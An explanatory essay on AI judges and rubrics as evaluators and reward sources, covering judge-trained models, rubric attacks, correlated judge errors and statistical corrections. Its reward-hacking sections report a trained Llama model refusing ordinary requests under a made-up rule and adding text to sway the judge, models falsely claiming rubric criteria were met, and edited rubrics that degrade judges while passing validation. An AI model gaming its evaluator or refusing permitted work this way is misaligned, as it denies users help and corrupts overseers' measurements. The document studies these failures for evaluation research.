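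A new method usually beats the older ones in the paper that introduces it, so the system could have learned just to pick the newer method. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older method won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing descriptions didn't lead the system to pick them. They then had a language model suggest hundreds of other shortcuts, such as preferring more specialised methods. On average, accuracy was 81% where the shortcut pointed to the winner and 69% where it pointed to the loser, so the system relies somewhat on such features but does well without them.

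The most realistic test used 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, in which researchers had spent over 100 hours on each idea. The system got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so the test needs repeating with more projects.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) got a similar result with a much smaller model in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, and their 8-billion-parameter model reached 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. Leaderboard entries come from different papers, so some methods may have won because their authors had more computing power or tuned them better.

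These labels are cleaner than citations, but they show only whether a method works. They don't show whether the problem was worth solving, which is a large part of what TASTE's researchers had to judge. Citations also reflect importance, but popularity affects them too. A team could train one judge on each kind of label and look closely at ideas where the two judges disagree.

Written reasoning did not help in these studies. Accuracy fell from 77% to 48% when Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason before answering, probably because the model learned from its own poor explanations. Mule and colleagues used better explanations, but accuracy still fell by about six points. Gong and colleagues also got better results with plain labels. Scientific Judge writes out its reasoning for every pair. A version trained to give only the answer would need much less compute in a round robin and might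 predict citations just as well.

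## When a model is trained to please the judge

A judge that supplies the reward for training, as Scientific Judge did for the idea generator, has a harder job than one that only grades finished work. A model in training tries many outputs and learns to produce more of whatever scores well. It therefore tends to find outputs the judge overrates, even if none of them appeared when the judge was tested.

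Suppose the museum trains its caption writer on a judge's scores from 0 to 10. Of every 1,000 captions, the untrained writer produces 900 plain ones that deserve a 5, 99 good ones that deserve a 7, and one that merely tells visitors it follows the curator's notes. That last one deserves a 2, but the judge gives it a 9. The judge scores the other 999 correctly, so a test on 100 captions would probably miss the problem. Suppose also that when one kind of caption scores two points higher than another, each round of training doubles its share relative to the other.

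| Round | Plain | Good | Self-praising | Judge's average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 0.1% | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 33% | 58% | 9% | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 91% | 8.8 | 2.4 |

Real quality improves at first, as good captions replace plain ones, then collapses while the judge's scores keep rising. By round ten, the judge is wrong about 91% of captions, although it hasn't changed. A statistical correction based on its errors on the original captions would no longer apply.

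### Fooling the standard as well as the judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in a controlled experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the standard of quality and had it score answers from 0 to 9 on a wide range of requests. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores, using about 164,000 examples. Some of these smaller judges gave only a score, while others wrote out their reasoning first. Most of the reasoning judges learned to do this by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.

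Each small judge then supplied the reward for training chat models with four to eight billion parameters. Liu and colleagues had both the training judge and the standard judge score the trained models' responses to 1,000 new requests. They published these scores as curves, so the last two columns of the table describe them in words. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance.

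| Training judge | Agreement with standard | Training judge's scores | Standard judge's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 0.88 | Mostly reach the maximum, 9 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 0.90 | High | Rise, then fall |
| 8B, reasons, no imitation | 0.86 | High | Rise, then fall |
| 4B, reasons, with imitation | 0.86 | Almost 9 | Keep rising, very high |
| 8B, reasons, with imitation | 0.89 | Almost 9 | Keep rising, very high |

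A judge's agreement with the standard on the fixed test poorly predicted how the models it trained would score. The 14B score-only judge agreed with the standard slightly more than the 4B reasoning judge did, yet the models it trained ended up scoring much lower by that standard. Larger score-only judges delayed the fall in scores but didn't prevent it. A penalty for straying too far from the original model didn't prevent it either.

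Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that one of the trained models, Llama 3.1 8B, had stopped doing what users asked, even though the reasoning judges had looked like the solution. It refused ordinary requests, claimed that a rule forbade them, and added text assuring the judge that the refusal was correct. When a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits for success, the model wrote no essay, and the standard judge gave it 9 out of 9. Warnings in the judge's prompt didn't solve the problem.

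The small judges had probably copied the standard judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, so answers that fooled a small judge also fooled the standard judge. The results from reasoning judges that skipped the imitation stage support this explanation, because models trained with them as the judge fooled only that judge.

The same Llama model also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a popular benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a fixed rival. It scored 89.6% in creative writing, just above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and not far below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but only 39.1% on technical prompts. A second Llama model, trained on a judge that compares answers in pairs, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on technical prompts, and it too relied on text aimed at the judge.

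The 8-billion-parameter model had not learned to write as well as o3. Its score shows that GPT-4.1 sometimes rates text that manipulates it above an honest attempt at the task, even when the model that wrote the text never trained against GPT-4.1. This doesn't discredit the other models on the list, but without reading the answers, nobody can tell whether a score of 90% was earned honestly. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b may share weaknesses because both come from OpenAI. Repeating the test with Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other default judge, would show whether the trick also works on another company's model.

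### Fiction gives the opposite ranking

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, ran a similar experiment on LitBench's stories. Their standard was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the Reddit votes, which agreed with 79% of votes on held-out pairs. They trained smaller judges on its verdicts, then used those judges to train models to write stories.

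Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on the fixed test at every size. But according to the standard, judges that only answered A or B trained better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. When the judge and the writer both had 4 billion parameters, the best writer reached an Elo rating of 961 with an answer-only judge and 803 with a reasoning judge. On the usual Elo scale, the higher-rated writer would win about 71% of comparisons. Greater accuracy didn't always help among judges of the same type either, since some partly trained reasoning judges produced better writers than the fully trained version.

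The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges had no written reasoning from the standard to imitate, and Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges also failed when they weren't trained to imitate the standard's reasoning. One explanation that fits both results is that the standard rewards models whose judge learned most directly from it, including its blind spots. Both standards are models, and when Raychev and colleagues tried a different judge in a small follow-up, the result was inconclusive. Neither study therefore shows which kind of judge trains writers that people prefer.

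### Rubric edits that pass validation

A judge can also go wrong before training starts, when somebody revises its rubric. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found edits that preserved a judge's agreement with people on the validation set but lowered it on other data. The table shows Qwen3-14B's percentage agreement with human preferences when used as the judge.

| Other data | Validation, original rubric | Validation, edited | Other data, original rubric | Other data, edited |
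|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, real users' chats | 72.8 | 73.2 | 61.9 | 52.4 |
| Helpfulness, creative tasks | 72.8 | 72.1 | 59.1 | 54.5 |
| Harmlessness, RMB collection | 68.6 | 70.6 | 82.6 | 54.7 |
| Harmlessness, SafeRLHF collection | 67.4 | 69.1 | 69.8 | 62.7 |

In the worst case, agreement fell by 27.9 points, nearly to the level of guessing, while agreement on the validation set rose. Ding and colleagues were looking for harmful edits, so these losses are not typical. But rubrics tuned only to do well on the validation set also lost between 0.9 and 4.7 points on three of the four other collections, and gained 2.4 on the fourth.

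Models trained on the shifted verdicts inherited the shift. Ding and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on verdicts from the original rubric and another on verdicts from the edited one, then had DeepSeek-V3 compare their answers. Outside the validation domain, the second copy won only 40.2% of comparisons for helpfulness and 41.7% for harmlessness. With training and testing on the validation domain, it won only 43.1% and 33.7%. The edited rubric had kept its agreement rate there, but an agreement rate doesn't show which mistakes a judge makes, and a model trained on the judge's verdicts learns from all of them. In Ding and colleagues' examples, the affected models gave one-word answers where a short explanation would have helped, or refused harmless requests.

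Reading the edited rubrics would not have exposed the problem, because human reviewers tended to prefer them to the originals. Validating on a second collection cut the largest helpfulness loss from 9.5 points to 4.3 but left the 27.9-point loss unchanged. A majority vote of three judges reduced those losses only to 5.8 and 25.7 points. A team that revises a rubric the way Netflix does therefore needs human labels from every area where it will use the verdicts, not just a held-out set from the familiar area.

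### Turning a rubric into a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics like HealthBench's to train a model instead of testing one. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, after reading a reference answer to each. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. An essential criterion is that the response gives the safe dose for the first four hours, and an important one is that it explains why not to correct the whole deficit at once.

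In the simplest version, GPT-4o-mini checks an answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. Essential criteria count 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and criteria for avoiding a common mistake 0.9. The reward is much like a HealthBench score, except that an answer earns points for avoiding a mistake instead of losing them for making one. The model being trained writes 16 answers to each question and learns from their rewards through GRPO, the method that trained Scientific Judge. A second version, in which the judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10, worked better overall.

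The best version outperformed training on a judge's 1-to-10 score without a rubric, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Gunjal and colleagues compared several sources of reward in a separate test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations.

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 23.9 |
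| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference | 32.0 |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference | 35.9 |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8 |

Most of the improvement came from giving the judge any detailed guidance at all, and a plain reference answer produced about two thirds of it. The HealthBench gains are also hard to interpret because GPT-4o-mini both trained the models and graded them. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because its multiple-choice questions have an answer key.

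### Better judges and incomplete rubrics

Later work from the same company, Scale AI, suggests that GPT-4o-mini was too weak for this job. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on its verdicts and checked those verdicts with three stronger judges not used in training. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited. On medical questions, the share that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. GPT-4o-mini had often accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion or merely mentioned the right topic.

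With gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. HealthBench results also kept improving until the end of training, whereas with GPT-4o-mini as the judge they peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of the gain.

But a stronger judge couldn't fix the rubric. The three stronger judges preferred the gpt-oss-trained model to the original on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers had become more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91). About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and under 9% avoiding something. Farrow and colleagues found the same gap in testing, where answers lost no points for a wrong dose if no criterion mentioned it. In training, this gap encourages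 the model to keep adding material until it makes such mistakes.

The 78.4% may overstate the damage, since Lukassen and colleagues found that judges from 2026 often penalize padded answers too heavily. In a similar experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), another judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had the opposite preference, choosing the rubric-trained model in 262 of 300 pairs of research answers. Yet the answers it preferred passed a check for redundancy at most 1% of the time, compared with 35% to 42% for the untrained model. People would have to read the answers to determine whether the extra material was worth having.

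### Second judges and changing rubrics

A second judge can show when to stop training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade it every 20 steps. Claude costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which is affordable for occasional checks. On difficult HealthBench conversations, the model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. On science questions, its score from Claude fell more than 21 points from its peak.

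The size of the gap may only mean that Claude is stricter, but a constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. The check fails if the model learns something that fools both judges, as happened in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where the second judge's score kept rising. So a team should read some answers even when the two judges agree, particularly after a sudden improvement.

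Yang and colleagues also tried ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that a trick aimed at one criterion wouldn't always work. For the largest model, ignoring about half raised Claude's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. The best score at any point in training hardly changed in medicine (31.5% compared with 31.2%) and rose by about two points in science. The method mostly slows the decline, so it helps a team less if they already stop training when the score peaks.

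Regrading a model's answers can show how much a particular trick has inflated its scores. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed to have satisfied the rubric without giving the required explanation. The researchers regraded suspicious answers from different stages of training. They required the judge to quote supporting text for each criterion it credited, and removed the credit where the quotation was missing or had no real content. Automated audits may catch less obvious cases. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), researchers planted eight biases in judges, and models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps. An auditing agent that couldn't see the judge flagged all six runs where this happened.

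Updating the rubric during training addresses tricks that nobody foresaw. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a language model compared pairs of answers as training went on and added criteria based on the comparisons. Models trained this way did better than models trained on fixed rubrics written by people, even though the final test used none of the new criteria. *CARE* (2026) likens this to the older practice of collecting fresh human preferences during training, which is slow and expensive. Using a model to find new faults saves time and money, but any fault the model doesn't detect will stay out of the rubric.

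### Asking people again

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had human experts evaluate their model's output, a check that Scientific Thinker never had. They trained a Qwen model to write research plans, using rubrics another model had extracted from published papers. A frozen copy of the original Qwen model was the judge. Early runs produced ever longer plans, so they set a strict length limit. Machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours evaluating the plans and preferred the trained model's for 70% of research goals.

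Rubric training can produce improvements that experts recognise, even with a fairly weak judge. The length limit may have helped by blocking the easiest way to satisfy more criteria, which is to write a longer plan. Goel and colleagues didn't have experts compare plans from runs with and without the limit, so it's unclear how much the limit helped.

In a smaller check in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), three evaluators compared 30 pairs of research reports without knowing which system wrote them. On factual support, the rubric-trained model won 15, tied 8 and lost 7 against its closest rival. If the two systems were equally good, a result at least this favourable would occur about one time in fifteen, so a check of this size can detect only large differences.

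Existing expert work makes it easier to test a judge before training begins. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) compared model-written sections of academic papers with the published originals. Standard judges preferred the models' versions in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. If the published sections are better, training on such a judge would make a model's writing worse. With rubrics tuned on other expert-written sections, the judge scored the human versions higher on new papers. But the tuned rubrics might partly reward features that merely mark a text as human, and a model could learn to imitate those during training. To find out, experts would have to compare sections the model wrote before and after training.

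## When judges agree with each other but not with people

A second judge can expose a model that has learned to fool the first, but only if the two judges make different mistakes. The same is true of a panel, in which several judges score the same output and a team uses their majority verdict or average score.

Suppose each of the museum's judges gives the right verdict on 80% of captions. The table compares judges whose mistakes are independent with judges that share a blind spot. In the second group, every judge gets the same 15% of captions wrong, and their other mistakes are independent.

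| | Independent mistakes | Common blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges agree | 68% | 91% |
| One judge is wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Majority of 3 is wrong | 10% | 16% |
| Majority of 15 is wrong | 0.4% | 15% |

The judges that share a blind spot agree with one another more often, but adding more of them hardly helps. You can't tell from their agreement alone whether they are judging well or making the same mistakes.

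### Five judges and eight Indian languages

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges' agreement with one another to their agreement with people. The study used 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life, written in Bengali, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Tamil and Telugu. Three people and five AI judges (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B) rated every answer.

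The first of the three rubrics, task quality, covers whether an answer meets requirements that a rater can check. The second, linguistic acceptability, covers whether it sounds grammatical and natural to a native speaker. The third covers hallucinations, or unsupported content. Mukherjee and colleagues class the last two as subjective. That is debatable for hallucinations, but people agreed about them no more than about linguistic acceptability. The table gives the average correlation between raters.

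| Rubric | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

On the two subjective rubrics, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. A team that measured only agreement among judges would miss this gap. Some examples suggest what the judges had in common. On health questions, they rewarded medical completeness, while people also cared whether the advice was affordable and reassuring.

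The "geometry" in the title is correlation expressed as an angle. Mukherjee and colleagues treat each rater's scores as an arrow and measure the angle between two arrows. An angle of 0 degrees means a correlation of 1, 60 degrees means 0.5, and 90 degrees means 0.

Matching an average is easier than matching one person. To keep the comparison fair, they set aside one of the three people at a time and compared both that person and the judges with the average of the other two. The table gives the angles in degrees, where smaller is better.

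| Compared with two people's average | Task quality | Linguistic acceptability | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 60.7 | 75.4 | 73.1 |
| Panel of two | 55.5 | 71.2 | 69.1 |
| Panel of five | 51.2 | 67.6 | 65.5 |
| The third person | 56.4 | 64.4 | 63.8 |

Two judges together did as well as a person on task quality, but even five did not on the subjective rubrics. Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolate that no panel of such judges, of any size, would reach the human level on those rubrics.

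The extrapolation is much less certain than the measurements. It assumes that each new judge adds about 60% as much as the one before, but the gains from averaging normally shrink more slowly as a panel grows. Fitting the standard formula for averages to the same figures suggests that about ten judges would match one person on hallucinations and a few dozen would match one person on language.

But a panel that beats one person can still be a poor substitute for several. By the same formula, the average of five people would correlate at about 0.63 with the other two people's average on hallucinations, compared with 0.41 for the five judges.

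The result also has limits. Only one rubric could be checked, and the gap between the judges' agreement with one another and their agreement with people ranged from large in Bengali to almost nothing in Telugu.

Choosing judges from different companies may not make their mistakes independent. In a second test, 14 judges scored health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The three pairs of judges with the most similar scores were each made up of models from different companies, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-Next were the closest. In Rwanda, too, the best weighted combination of judges matched the doctors on only one more criterion than the best single judge.

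Mukherjee and colleagues used the health advice to test ways of improving a judge. The simplest was to rescale its scores, stretching and shifting them to fit people's. With fewer than about 40 human-labelled answers, rescaling was so unreliable that the corrected scores might have had no correlation with people's. With 160 answers, a trained version of Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, reached a correlation of 0.144, barely above the 0.136 without rescaling. The small gain is unsurprising, because rescaling a judge's scores doesn't change how it ranks the answers.

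Putting two or three human-rated examples in the prompt worked better, and raised a trained Sarvam-M to 0.184. The untrained model did equally well overall with such examples, although only the trained one improved on all four rubrics. Both results are still low, and nobody knows how close they come to the human level because the health ratings don't record which person gave which score.

### Screening judges without human labels

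A team can reject some judges before it has any human labels. DeShong and colleagues did this for an AI coach that gives feedback to dental-hygiene students. They trained two small models as coaches, then scored them on seven measures using five judges, three run on their own computers and two commercial.

They first looked for missing, impossible or constant scores. They then compared each local judge with the two commercial judges on seven measures. A local judge passed a measure if its agreement with the commercial judges was not detectably different from their agreement with each other, and it had to pass at least four of the seven. Finally, they checked whether a judge favoured its own model family and whether the choice of coach depended on the choice of judge.

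Two of the local judges passed six measures, and no judge showed detectable favouritism. The checks also showed that some of one coach's answers had been cut short, and that one commercial judge reported hallucinations that no other judge reported. Neither problem was obvious from the raw scores. The scores did not clearly separate the two coaches.

This kind of screening can rule out a judge that is broken, inconsistent with the others or openly biased. It can't show that the remaining judges are right, because it compares each judge only with two other models. In Mukherjee and colleagues' tests, a typical judge of linguistic acceptability would have passed, since it agreed with the other judges as well as they agreed with one another. The commercial judge that flagged extra hallucinations may have been wrong, or it may have been the only one to detect them. Passing also means only that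 the team found no difference, and differences are harder to find in a small sample.

DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that Claude wrote the training scenarios, that no dental-hygiene expert has checked them, and that no expert has graded the coaches' feedback. The screening is a way to save experts' time by giving them fewer judges to check.

### Shared mistakes in automated research

Shared mistakes are most dangerous when it isn't safe to wait and see who was right. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which AI agents research whether the next, more capable AI system is safe to use. They argue that the plan could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

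In one example, an agent writes ten papers, each with some evidence that the next AI system isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). Suppose the odds of scheming start out even, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and the risk is about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same untested assumption about how such systems behave, together they may provide no more evidence than one paper. The odds are then 2 to 1, and the risk is about 33%. Each paper could be sound, and the mistake would be combining them as if they were independent.

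Scientists correct many of their errors because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other's work. Copies of one model have the same weights and training data, so they are less likely to catch one another's mistakes. Agents trained with the same reward model also inherit its biases. Human reviewers may not catch these mistakes either, because training agents to win reviewers' approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. Agents also make small judgement calls throughout routine work, such as which behaviours to test and how to present the results, so a reviewer can't check their judgement in one place.

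Bowkis and colleagues argue this point but don't measure it. They note that human researchers share assumptions too, as 19th-century physicists did when they believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and claim only that the problem is likely to be worse with AI. Mukherjee and colleagues' results give this claim some support, since judges from different companies leaned the same way on subjective questions. To measure the problem directly, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on tasks that experts can check but other people can't, and on finished research that the agents haven't seen.

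### Correcting a judge's average

If people can check some of the outputs, their labels can correct a judge's average even when the judge makes many mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does this with a 1978 formula for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The formula needs the judge's sensitivity (the share of good outputs it passes, which Kong and colleagues call recall) and its specificity (the share of bad outputs it fails).

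Suppose the museum's judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and it passes 60% of captions. The true pass rate is:

true pass rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%

If 500 of 1,000 captions are good, the judge passes 450 of the good ones and 150 of the bad ones, for a total of 600.

The size and direction of the error depend on what share of the captions are good. If 90% were good, the same judge would pass only 84%. The judge also makes improvements look smaller, so a true gain of ten percentage points appears as six.

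The corrected figure can be quite uncertain. If the curator labels 100 good and 100 bad captions to measure sensitivity and specificity, the margin of error on the 50% is about nine points, no matter how many captions the judge scores. If she instead labels 200 random captions and ignores the judge, the margin is seven points.

Using the judge with this correction is therefore worthwhile only if the judge is accurate enough. Lee and colleagues' results imply that it must be right about 85% of the time when half the outputs are good and it is equally accurate on good and bad ones. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

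The formula fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the judge then passes good and bad captions equally often and the formula divides by zero. It is nearly useless when the sum is just above 1. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the answer by ten points.

It also fails if the judge's error rates change after the team measures them, as they did when the museum trained its caption writer on a judge's scores. Suppose such training lowers specificity from 0.7 to 0.4, and half the new captions are good. The judge passes 75% of all the new captions, and the formula with the old error rates gives 75% as the share that are good, so the team would report a large improvement where there was none.

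The formula allows the share of good captions to change, but a popular alternative, prediction-powered inference, generally doesn't. In its simplest form, it measures how far the judge's average is from people's on the labelled captions, then adjusts every later average by that amount. If half the labelled captions are good, the judge overstates their pass rate by ten points. On a new batch in which 90% are good, the judge passes 84%, and subtracting ten points gives 74%, whereas the formula gives the correct 90%.

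Both methods treat the human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have settled their disagreements by an agreed method. On a subjective rubric, another group of raters might produce a different sensitivity, specificity and "true" rate. Correcting an average also doesn't show which captions the judge got wrong, so it can't fix the rewards for a model in training.

### How many labels a judge can save

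Prediction-powered inference makes better use of labels when they come from a random sample of the outputs under test. In the museum's case, optimally combining 200 such labels with the judge's verdicts gives a margin of error of about 5.5 points. The curator would need 320 labels to get the same margin without the judge.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can do better than this best combination, unless it uses extra information about the individual outputs. The benefit depends on the correlation *r* between the judge's verdicts and people's:

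effective number of labels = actual number / (1 − *r*²)

For the museum's judge, *r*² is 0.375, which gives 200 / (1 − 0.375) = 320. This is an upper limit that a team approaches as the judge scores more outputs.

Their main result applies when a judge is no better than the model it grades, meaning that its verdicts match the true labels at least half the time but no more often than the model gives good answers. In that case *r*² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most double the value of each label. A team that would have needed 1,000 labels without the judge still needs at least 500, however many outputs the judge scores.

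If a new model fails on 10% of questions and the judge is wrong about 15% of its answers, the judge makes more mistakes than the model, so its verdicts don't help much in finding where the model fails. The limit is higher for better judges. One that makes half as many mistakes as the model could in principle make each label as useful as four labels without a judge.

Tests of real models gave similar results. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench, judges less than doubled the value of the labels in almost every case. The exception was when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The proof also does not rule out larger savings where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where a team has enough data to train a specialised judge.

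The proof's condition often doesn't hold for judgements of taste. A strong writing model might win only 60% of its comparisons while the judge agrees with people on 70%, so the limit of two need not apply. The formula still applies, and its implications are discouraging. If people and the judge each choose both sides about equally often, *r* is twice the agreement rate minus 1. A judge that agrees with people 60% of the time, as the best judge did on TASTE's research proposals, makes 100 labels worth about 104. At 78%, the rate for LitBench's trained story judges, 100 labels are worth about 146. Doubling the labels' value takes about 85% agreement.

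High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving, though. Dorner and colleagues show that for any agreement rate from 50% to just below 100%, a judge's verdicts can be uncorrelated with the truth. This can happen when nearly all outputs are good.

High agreement also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. A judge with 85% agreement could overstate one model's score by 15 points and understate another's by 15. It could then rank the two in the wrong order even if they were almost 30 points apart, and new models often differ by only a few points.

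### How many people should rate each output

All these methods need human labels, so a team must choose between having many outputs rated once and having fewer rated by several people. Pandita, Korn and colleagues at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied this choice in *Forest vs Tree* (2025). They built a simulator from five sets of human ratings, covering toxic comments, unsafe chatbot conversations, offensive texts and tweets about jobs.

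Pandita and colleagues simulated two models, one of which was better by design. For each item, the better model's answers followed the same spread of opinion as people's, and the other model's answers followed a distorted version. The researchers then divided budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings in different ways, with between one and 500 raters per item, and tested which divisions reliably revealed the difference between the models.

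*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) concludes that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often take more than ten. Even so, for every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer in total were enough on at least one measure.

The best division between items and raters depended on the measure. Adding items is generally better for measuring how often a model matches the majority's verdict, while adding raters is better for measuring whether it reproduces the range of opinion. Suppose 60% of qualified people would pass a caption. The majority of three random raters would fail it 35% of the time, and the majority of 11 would still fail it 25% of the time. Adding raters is an inefficient way to settle such a close case, but a vote of seven to four shows that people are divided.

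Raters' personal habits can further increase the number of raters each item needs. A strict rater is strict on every item, so their ratings aren't independent. When simulations in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for this, the best number of raters per item on one measure rose from 9 to 20 for toxic comments and from 40 to 100 for chatbot conversations. The evaluations also needed larger budgets.

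Two other studies favour spreading ratings over more items. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), rating each document once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested how well a few people's labels predict the rest. Spreading a fixed budget over more items did better in all 15 comparisons, clearly in 14. A second extra label on the same item helped a little more than a third as much as the first.

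These results are compatible with Pandita and colleagues', because rankings and averages mostly need more items, while measuring how people disagree needs more raters per item. Checking a judge of taste requires both. With 600 ratings to spend, the museum could have one curator grade each of 400 captions and five curators grade each of another 40. The 400 would show how often the judge disagrees with a curator, and the 40 would show how often curators disagree with one another.
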